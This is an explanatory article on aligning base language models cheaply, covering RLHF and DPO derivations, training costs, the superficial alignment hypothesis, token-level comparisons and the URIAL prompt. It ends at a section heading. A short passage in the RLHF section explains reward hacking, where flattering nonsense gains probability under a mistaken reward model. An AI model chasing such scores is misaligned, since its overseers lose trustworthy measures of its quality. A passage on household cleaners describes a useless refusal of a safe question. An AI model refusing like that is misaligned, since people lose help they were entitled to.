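# Low-resource alignment of large language models: cheap methods and the difficulty of getting answers that are both good and aligned

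## What alignment training does and what it costs

Low-resource alignment means making a large language model follow human preferences without the full training that developers normally use. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a base model on trillions of tokens to predict the next one. Further training on instructions and human preferences turns it into an aligned model, often released as the "instruct" or "chat" version. This further training needs labelled data, computing power and access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Low-resource methods avoid some of these requirements by prompting the base model, choosing among its answers, steering its choice of tokens, or training it on very little data. It is difficult to get answers that are both good and aligned with these methods.

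### Why a base model answers badly

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 trained on human feedback. It includes a well-known example in which the prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. In the published sample, GPT-3 continues with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang, and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT starts telling the story of people going to the moon.

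As a prediction, GPT-3's continuation is quite reasonable. On a web page, an exercise like this one often stands in a list of similar exercises. A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) · p(y₂|x, y₁) · p(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

Pretraining adjusts the weights so that this product is high for text that people wrote. It does not reward helping the person who typed the prompt.

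A base model often has the knowledge to answer a question but fails to present it properly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. It can also drift into worse text, since web text contains insults, scams and popular falsehoods. OpenAI listed untruthful and toxic outputs among GPT-3's faults.

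A base model's test score can fall far below its actual ability. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested Google's Gemma-2-27b on school maths problems preceded only by an instruction. The base model got 6.7% right and its aligned version 85.4%. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.3% for the same base model on the same collection of problems, using a test suite designed for base models. Such suites usually show a few solved problems first, so that the likeliest continuation is another solution. Scoring probably matters too, because *NUDGING* took the last number in each response as the answer, which can mark a model wrong if it solves the problem and then keeps writing. Missing mathematical knowledge therefore cannot explain most of the gap between 6.7% and 85.4%.

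### The standard pipeline

Developers close this gap in stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect prompts with example answers and train the model to assign a high probability to each token of those answers. SFT uses the same calculation as pretraining, but on different text. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), an openly documented recipe for aligning Meta's Llama models, used 939,344 prompts for this stage.

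SFT trains the model on one acceptable answer per prompt, without indicating which of its other answers are slightly worse and which are terrible. Preference data supplies this information. A human or a judging model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues assembled 354,192 of these comparisons, partly by comparing their own SFT model's answers with those of other models.

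The next step turns comparisons into a score. A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number r(x,y) for a prompt and an answer. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices:

P(answer A beats answer B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x,A) − r(x,B))))

The formula predicts that people will choose A over B about 73% of the time if A scores one point higher, and about 88% of the time if it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

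In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference.

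Many developers now add another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks an answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, and gives a fixed reward if it is correct. Lambert gives the current order as SFT, preference fine-tuning (RLHF and related methods), then this stage. It mostly builds skill at tasks whose answers can be checked, but it affects how the cost figures below should be read.

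### The objective and its solution

Maximising the reward alone would be a mistake, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people prefer. So RLHF charges the model for moving away from its starting point. For each prompt, training looks for the model π that maximises

average reward r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β controls how strongly π is penalized for diverging from the starting model. In ordinary RLHF the starting model is the SFT model, but low-resource methods often use the base model instead, which is why it is labeled π_base here.

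This problem has an exact solution:

π⋆(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, and makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why the solution holds, we take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x,y) = β log[π⋆(y|x) / π_base(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when π equals π⋆.

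The ideal aligned model keeps the base model's answers and reweights them by reward. Suppose the moon-landing prompt has only three possible answers, with these invented numbers.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | π⋆, β = 1 | π⋆, β = 0.5 | π⋆, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More prompts of the same kind | 70% | 0 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| One correct but dull sentence | 25% | 1 | 38.9% | 35.0% | 8.4% |
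| A clear explanation for a child | 5% | 2 | 21.1% | 51.7% | 91.2% |

At β = 0.5, the clear explanation has a weight of 0.05 · exp(2/0.5) = 2.73. The three weights sum to 5.28, so its probability is 2.73/5.28 = 51.7%. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the starting model and shifts more of the probability to the best answer.

Two limits follow from the formula and recur in almost every low-resource method. One is coverage, the probability that the base model already gives to good answers. If the clear explanation started at one in a million instead of 5%, and the list of prompts took up the difference, the explanation would rise to only about 20 in a million at β = 0.5. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

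The other limit is the reward model. If we add a fourth answer, some flattering nonsense with a base probability of 0.1%, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 6, its probability rises to about 19% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.5. This is reward hacking, a high score without the merit it should reflect, and the penalty limits it. Lambert and colleagues mostly found the same pattern in their experiments with verifiable rewards. As they lowered β and the model moved further from its start, its average score across all tests tended to fall.

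Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the same algebra. The rearranged formula expresses the reward through the ratio of two models' probabilities. Put that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and Z(x) cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning:

−log σ( β log[π(A|x)/π_base(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_base(B|x)] )

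Here A is the preferred answer, B the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training on this loss raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the starting model. DPO also takes much less compute than PPO. In a comparison by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, and PPO's average scores were similar or slightly lower. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved PPO.

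The formula for π⋆ is known, but computing Z(x) exactly would require scoring every possible answer, which is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. Training is one way to approximate π⋆. Many low-resource methods approximate it without changing the weights. They draw several answers and favour those with high reward, apply the reward token by token, or estimate the ratio between π⋆ and π_base from a pair of small models. Prompting and editing a model's internal activations do not start from this formula, but we can still ask how closely they approximate π⋆.

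### What the training costs

*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what a method saves by not training: labelled data, compute, and the need for access to weights. The owners of closed models such as GPT-4 do not release the weights, so outsiders can work only with inputs and outputs. But methods that avoid training may use more compute per answer. Drawing sixteen answers and keeping one takes roughly sixteen times as much compute as drawing one, for every prompt. Past some number of prompts, training therefore takes less compute overall. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) puts that number at about 267,000 for one image-generation case.

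Fei and colleagues motivate their method by citing the compute used in the RLHF stage of Tülu 3 405B, which took 11,776 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. That matches the 46 hours on 256 chips that Lambert and colleagues report, but "RLHF" is a loose label, because the reward came from checked answers to maths problems and not from a model of human preferences. The figure excludes SFT and DPO, and Lambert's team stopped the run after 75 steps because it ran into compute limits. The same stage took 2,880 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model and 520 for the 8-billion one.

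*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a fuller account, measuring every stage of training for Olmo 3, the open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in late 2025. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model took 647 H100 hours for SFT, 775 for DPO and 5,706 for reinforcement learning. The total of 7,128 hours comes to about $14,000 at $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use. Instruct also builds on an earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning, which took another 18,070 hours and is shared with the Think model. Even with that round included, alignment cost about 2.3% as much as the base model.

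Reasoning also affects how much compute alignment training takes. The Think model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and its DPO and reinforcement learning took 96,561 GPU hours, mostly spent generating text to learn from. The split between stages also varies. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records about 17,205 GPU hours of SFT for a model from October 2026 and only 763 for the released reinforcement learning run.

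These prices cover only final runs, which account for a small part of the compute. Morrison and colleagues found that more than 91% of the compute in every post-training stage went into experiments, failed runs and the search for settings. For DPO the share was 97%, or roughly 35 hours for each hour of the final run. Post-training all the Olmo 3 models took about 1.78 million GPU hours, or about $3.6 million at the same $2 an hour. Final runs used about 138,000 of those hours. Generating synthetic training data for these and other stages took another 4.9 million hours on a different, weaker type of chip.

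The case for cheap methods rests mainly on the cost of the data, the failed attempts, and repeating the work for each new base model. Many companies could afford the final run itself. The case is weaker for a team that reuses someone else's finished recipe, because it avoids much of this cost.

### Quality and alignment, and how researchers test them

An answer can be low in quality or harmful, and it can fail in either way separately. If somebody asks which household cleaners they should never mix, the reply "I'm sorry, I can't discuss dangerous chemicals" harms nobody directly, but it is useless, and the person may go on to mix bleach with ammonia. If somebody asks for an email that will trick an elderly customer into giving up a bank password, a polished, persuasive email is harmful even though it would pass a test of quality alone.

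Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish functional alignment, which covers performing tasks accurately and reliably, from normative alignment, which covers safety, ethics and the user's preferences. Few tests measure both kinds, and seven of them recur in research on low-resource methods.

| Test | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 everyday instructions | How often a judging model prefers the answer to a reference model's; the length-controlled version corrects for the judge's liking for long answers |
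| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from real users | Win rate against a fixed baseline model, again with a model as judge |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | A judging model's mark from 1 to 10 |
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's collection of human choices between assistant replies, for helpfulness and harmlessness | Often a reward model's score or a win rate on its prompts |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception | Share of truthful answers |
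| GSM8K | Grade-school maths word problems | Share of correct final numbers |
| HumanEval | 164 short Python programming tasks | Share of tasks for which the code passes its tests |

All of these tests have flaws, especially those that use a model as judge, but they are good enough to show that quality and alignment can move in opposite directions, even under expensive training. Lambert and colleagues report the following scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after each training stage. The safety score is an average over six further tests, and HumanEval here allows ten attempts per task.

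| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.4 | 46.8 | 76.2 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| + DPO | 33.5 | 56.1 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 87.2 |
| + verifiable rewards | 34.5 | 55.0 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 85.5 |

DPO nearly triples the chat win rate but lowers the safety score by six points. Chat and safety scores diverge more in other models. Magpie 8B, another open chat model in the same comparison, has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score in its size group, 49.0, and the lowest safety score, 46.4. Someone who looked only at the chat benchmark would pick it as the best aligned model in the group.

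The small drop in HumanEval is an example of the alignment tax, the loss of ability on other tasks that alignment training causes. OpenAI used the term for InstructGPT, which scored lower on some academic language tests after training on customers' prompts. Mixing a small fraction of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss. The effect of alignment varies widely between models. On GSM8K, with only an instruction before the question, Fei and colleagues measured 18.8% for the base model OLMo-7b and 14.1% for its aligned version, whereas Gemma-2-27b rose from 6.7% to 85.4% after alignment. Pan and colleagues list better-preserved knowledge as an advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. That is plausible for stored knowledge, but a method that changes the output tokens can still spoil a correct answer.

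## Where base models and aligned models differ

Low-resource alignment assumes that base models already have most of the knowledge and skill that aligned models show. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. For example, web text contains exam papers, adverts, quarrels and patient explanations, and on this view alignment mainly teaches the model to write like the patient explanations.

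If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, and people often liked its answers as much as those of far more heavily trained models. This result supports the claim only indirectly, because it doesn't show what changed in the model or whether the same method would work for harder tasks.

The hypothesis also combines claims that might not all be true. A model might get nearly all its knowledge from pretraining and still need a lot of further training to use it well. A change can look small by one measure, such as the number of tokens affected, and large by another, such as the probability of a whole answer. Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis comes from researchers measuring different things.

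### Token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and aligned models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an aligned model answer a question, always taking its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point, then checked where the aligned model's next token ranked in the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

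When Llama-2-7b was compared with its chat version, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice (unshifted), and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, only about 5–8% of tokens were shifted, meaning they fell outside the base model's top three. Many were words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", which set the tone of an answer or introduce a warning or refusal. The facts were mostly unshifted, including the breed's name, weight and length in an answer about the Chihuahua. The models also differed less as the answer went on.

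This is good evidence that the base model has the facts, but weaker evidence that it is close to giving the answer, because at every step it was continuing text that the aligned model had written. The base model's most probable token differed from the aligned model's token at about 22% of positions. If the base model had been generating on its own, it would have been writing a different answer after the first such difference.

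A few shifted tokens can also make an answer very improbable. A token ranked fourth or lower has a base probability of at most 25%, since at least three others are as likely. A 150-token answer with 7% of its tokens shifted has about ten of these, so the base model gives that exact answer a probability of at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million, even if the other 140 tokens each have probability 1. Many other wordings would be just as good, so the total probability of good answers is much higher. But "only a few tokens differ" does not imply that good answers are easy to sample from a base model. Some shifted tokens also affect more than style, such as a "cannot" that may determine whether the model helps with a fraud.

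Fei and colleagues tested whether the base model's probabilities predict where these differences occur. They used larger models, Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, along with OLMo-7b, and took 200 questions each from school maths, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. Like Lin and colleagues, they counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's token ranked below third in the base model. The differences were concentrated where the base model's top probability was low. When Llama-2-70b gave its most likely token a probability below 10% on maths problems, it differed from its chat version more than 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top probability below 50% in the base model, but these included over 80% of the alignment-related positions.

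Uncertainty is therefore a useful sign of an alignment-related position, and it requires no extra computation because the base model computes these probabilities anyway. But if alignment-related positions are as rare in these models as Lin and colleagues found, they account for only about 35–60% of the uncertain ones. Many of the others are probably ordinary choices, such as between two synonyms. Up to a fifth of alignment-related positions also go undetected, because the base model puts at least half its probability on a token other than the one the aligned model would choose.

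Fei and colleagues then checked whether a small aligned model could supply the missing tokens. At alignment-related positions, the large aligned model's choice was among the small model's top three tokens 58–88% of the time in the Llama-2 and Gemma-2 families, depending on the task, but only 38–47% of the time in OLMo. Alignment therefore often has similar effects at these positions across model sizes, but a small model is not always a reliable substitute.

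### The opening of an answer

Since the differences are largest early on, a good opening might do much of the work of alignment. Song, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Well Begun is Half Done*, tested this in a preliminary experiment using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For an answer y of n tokens to a prompt x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · [log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … ] )

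A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. The lower the perplexity, the more likely the model would have been to generate the text itself.

Song and colleagues took more than 700 prompts, each with a well-aligned answer, from a preference dataset they had built. They kept the first 100 tokens of each answer as the aligned opening and had base models write nine other 100-token openings for each prompt. They then ranked the aligned opening among the ten by perplexity under the base model and, separately, by the score a reward model gave the full response built on each opening.

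The aligned opening ranked in the middle by perplexity, so base models were not especially likely to produce it, even though it helped lead to a high-reward response. The researchers then went through the aligned answers token by token and measured the base model's perplexity on the next 50 tokens. Perplexity fell as the model was given more of the aligned answer, and fell fastest at the start. They concluded that aligning a base model is difficult mainly at the beginning of an answer, and that the model can continue well from a good opening.

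A middling rank is fairly encouraging for coverage. The nine competitors were the base model's own samples, so an opening from elsewhere that ranks in the middle is about as likely under the model as what it normally writes. The base model can produce such openings but isn't especially likely to. The reward ranking is harder to interpret because the score for a full response also reflects its first 100 tokens, so part of the advantage could come from the opening itself rather than from a better continuation.

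Perplexity may also fall because text usually becomes easier to predict as context builds up. Yang (2026) studies this narrowing in *Beyond Surface Alignment* using the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. To calculate it, one takes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (the average of −log p over the possible tokens), averages it over the length of the output, and exponentiates the result. Four equally likely tokens give a branching factor of 4, while two tokens at 97% and 3% give about 1.14. The branching factor is roughly a model's perplexity on its own text.

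Yang found that the branching factor fell as answers got longer in both Llama-3-70B and its aligned version. When Yang replaced a model's own text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued writing. This happened in both base and aligned models, so some of the narrowing comes from writing itself rather than from alignment. Alignment adds a sharp concentration of probability early in the answer, which supports Song and colleagues on the importance of the opening. But because the branching factor also falls in base models, falling perplexity alone cannot show that an aligned opening has a special effect. Comparing aligned openings with equally long openings of ordinary text would separate the two effects.

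However, a good opening to an answer may not be enough. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a learned score to steer the tokens of two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and compared rules for deciding which tokens to steer. One rule chose the first tokens of the answer, another chose positions with high entropy, and others used attention patterns or random selection. They tested the rules on 100 harmful requests and 100 everyday instructions, and scored the answers with a separate reward model.

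Choosing which tokens to steer by entropy gave the best results at nearly every proportion of tokens steered. Choosing by position was competitive only on harmful requests when few tokens were steered. On everyday instructions, its results got worse as it steered more tokens. This makes sense if a refusal is mostly settled in its first few words, whereas a helpful answer can go wrong anywhere that several continuations are plausible. Hu and colleagues also got their best results by steering 20–80% of tokens, many more than the 5–8% that Lin and colleagues counted as shifted. These figures do not contradict each other, because a reward can improve a token choice even where base and aligned models would agree. They suggest, however, that correcting only the most obvious differences misses some possible gains in quality.

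Entropy is also an imperfect marker because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, an uncertain position may be unimportant and a confident choice can have large consequences later. Their comparison of rules used only very small models, but its results agree with what Fei and colleagues found in models of up to 70 billion parameters. Uncertainty therefore seems a better general guide than position, with safety as a partial exception.

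### How much information adaptation takes

Counting tokens cannot settle how much a base model lacks. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring it in bits. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a model's weights θ for free, then the complexity of task T at score δ is

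C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest length of a program P such that P, using θ, scores at least δ on T

A program that solves school maths problems from scratch would need to encode English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be enormous. If the program can use a pretrained model, it might need only a good prompt. In this framework, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

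Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones that work. Each program is a Python script, and the researchers exclude standard software libraries when they measure its length. Some scripts contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model before using it, and others contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights.

The prompts and examples are compressed using the model's own predictions. A token that the model gives a 50% probability takes one bit, and one with a 1% probability takes about 6.6 bits. Prompts and examples close to what the model would write anyway therefore take few bits, which closely relates their compressed size to coverage.

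The experiments covered SmolLM3 3B, an open model from Hugging Face, and two Olmo 3 models. The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), English-to-French translation (scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations), and IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check.

| Pretrained model | Task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | 4,358 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
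| Olmo 3 32B | GSM8K | about 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Translation | 3,992 bits (about 0.5 kilobytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | GSM8K | about 0.6 megabytes | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B | IFEval | about 3 megabytes | 68.5%, its best |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | about 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4%, its best |

Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A half-kilobyte program is about as long as a short paragraph, which is too short to teach arithmetic. The 32-billion-parameter model must already have had most of the ability, and the program only needed to draw it out. A version of Olmo 3 7B with random weights reached just 1.1% on GSM8K, even with the best program found, so the ability comes from pretraining. Raising the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 151 kilobytes.

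Reaching the best scores can take a much longer program. Olmo 3 7B needed megabytes to reach its highest score on IFEval, and SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. Storing three billion weights at 16 bits each takes about that much space, so the program was in effect a replacement model. These figures are upper limits, since a shorter program that nobody has found may do as well.

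Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, greatly reduced these lengths. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought little further improvement. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Post-training puts information into the weights that a program would otherwise have to supply. Part of the effect may simply come from the post-training data, which for both models included training material for GSM8K and IFEval.

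Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A 151-kilobyte adapter may be the product of a large dataset and many training runs with different settings. Anyone who wants to align a model with few resources has to do that search or find somebody who has already done it. The three tasks also measure answer quality much more than alignment. None of them tests whether a model refuses a harmful request or admits that it doesn't know something, and we cannot assume that these behaviors take equally few bits.

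### What further training adds

The strongest objection to the original hypothesis is that more post-training data keeps helping. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where they had that many. The tasks were maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law in the number of examples D:

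score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b is 5, for example, doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/5), or about 15%. Each further gain takes more data than the last, but the curve did not flatten out over the range tested, although the "small set of examples" corollary suggests it would.

They also used GPT-4o to classify the wrong answers of Llama-3 models and found that formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. So Zhou and colleagues appear to be right that a model can learn style from few examples, but a model that has done so can still be poor at the task.

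People can easily miss this difference if they judge answers by how well the answers read. Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 general examples of LIMA and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. GPT-4o then compared the models' answers.

| Task | Accuracy, general examples | Accuracy, task examples | Win rate, general examples | Win rate, task examples |
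|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On maths, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was right less than a third as often as the other. Many low-resource methods are very good at producing the style of an assistant, so a win rate alone can make them look much better than they are.

The extra examples did not necessarily teach the model new abilities. Training on GSM8K problems may partly make existing ability easier to use, as a good prompt does. The base model Gemma-2-27b got 6.7% of these problems right from an instruction alone, but 82.6% in tests by Song and colleagues that put four solved examples in the prompt and left its weights unchanged. Vergara-Browne and colleagues similarly argue that the hypothesis needs a target score, because a little information can bring a model close to a high score,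 while the last few points may still need much more.

The two sets of results are compatible. Raghavendra and colleagues show that a few examples are not enough to get the best performance on reasoning tasks, which refutes the strong form of the corollary. But a large part of the performance is accessible with very little information, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues show, and this supports the weaker claim that low-resource alignment depends on. We can't tell from either result exactly how much of the later improvement is new skill.

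*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what models represent internally with what they answer, using six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and scored both probes and answers with d′, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 means ordering about 76% of pairs correctly, and a negative value means ordering most pairs wrongly.

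The main task was to decide whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The probes separated the texts well, with median d′ values from 1.35 for short chat messages to 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or worse, and post-training lowered their d′ by 0.34 on average. The change varied a lot with the model, the text and the wording of the prompt, but average d′ fell in all six model families.

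On another task, post-training helped by an amount that depended on the base model. Models had to judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B answered with a d′ of −0.88. After SFT, its d′ rose to 4.54, the maximum possible. OLMo 2 7B rose from 0.80 to 3.36. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged these statements perfectly, presumably because their pretraining data contained instruction-like material.

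To locate the change in the network, Laubrock then joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. The upper layers did not determine the result, as they would have if post-training affected only the final output stage. For authorship of textbook summaries, Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after SFT. Putting the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model under the SFT version's upper layers gave 0.59, and the opposite combination gave −0.50. For negated statements, the change was mainly in the middle layers. Consistent with this, Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B gave neither a short program nor a good maths score.

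These experiments locate the change only roughly. Some combined models scored higher or lower than both of the models they came from, as the Apertus examples show, and Laubrock traced the authorship effect in just two models. There is better evidence for the broader finding that post-training mainly changed how a model used its information about a text to answer a question. Probes trained on a base model's representation of a text mostly still worked after post-training, so the information had largely survived. Laubrock considers this partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It supports the claim that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining but counts against the idea that alignment only changes the format, since the judgments also became better or worse.

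Labelled examples in the prompt can correct some of these misreadings without any training. Sixteen examples reliably improved authorship judgments in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. The post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five direct comparisons. Leaving the base model's weights unchanged avoids that loss, but a low-resource method then needs another way to fix the base model's own mistakes, such as those about negation.

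## Aligning a base model with a prompt

In-context alignment is the simplest way to get assistant-like answers from a base model. A developer writes some rules and a few questions with example answers, puts them before the user's question, and lets the base model continue the text. If d is the added text, x the user's question and y the answer, the model samples from p(y|d, x) instead of p(y|x), and its weights stay the same. A base model given only a request may continue with more requests, but after three questions with polite, detailed answers, it is much more likely to answer a fourth in the same way.

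### The URIAL prompt

The best-known prompt of this kind is URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), which Lin and colleagues published in 2023 alongside their comparison of base and aligned models. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and begins with rules that describe a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, call for detailed and well-structured answers, and allow the assistant to refuse. Three fixed question-answer pairs follow, with markers at the start and end of each question and answer.

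Two of the questions are ordinary, one about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights and the other about types of renewable energy. Both answers greet the user, restate the question, give a numbered list with a topic and details for each item, and close with a short summary. The third question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Its answer expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone trusted or reporting the theft.

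Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 800 ordinary requests and 200 designed to draw out harmful answers. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The results for Llama-2-7b were as follows.

| Method | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, question in a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
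| Base model, examples retrieved for each question | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Official chat version | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Three fixed examples in a good style did better than examples retrieved from a collection of 800,000 instruction-answer pairs. The fixed examples also require less computation, because a server can process them once and reuse the result for every question.

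On two stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official aligned versions, with 4.63 against 4.44 for Mistral-7b and 4.74 against 4.67 for Llama-2-70b. It also avoided some of the damage fine-tuning can do. Mistral-7b with URIAL correctly answered that Facebook had changed its corporate name to Meta, while the official Instruct version answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning may matter less than people had thought when the base model is good, although they expected coding, maths and agents to still need it.

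### Against better aligned models

This conclusion did not hold up well. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL to their official aligned versions on MT-Bench, which had supplied only 8% of Lin's test questions. Each cell below gives the URIAL score, then the official version's score.

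| Base model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
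| GPT-4-Base | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

URIAL outscored the official version on the first turn only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, and it never did so on average. Between Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B, the first-turn score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the official version's score rose from 7.37 to 8.96. So URIAL matched aligned models in 2023 partly because those models were not very well aligned, and it fell behind as developers improved their training a lot.

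The gap also depends on the task. With URIAL, Llama-3-70B scored 3.80 on maths and 4.35 on coding, while the official version scored 7.35 and 7.85. The gap was smaller on humanities questions, where the scores were 8.00 and 10.00.

Scores were particularly low on the second turn, a follow-up question. GPT-4-Base dropped from 7.96 on the first turn to 5.04, while the official GPT-4 stayed at about 9. Lin and colleagues had said URIAL could handle longer conversations, but their evidence was a case study. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the prompt failed because all its examples end after one answer.

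These scores measure helpfulness much more than safety. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print has no refusal among its examples, which cover renewable energy, a maths word problem and deep-frying a turkey.

### What makes the prompt work

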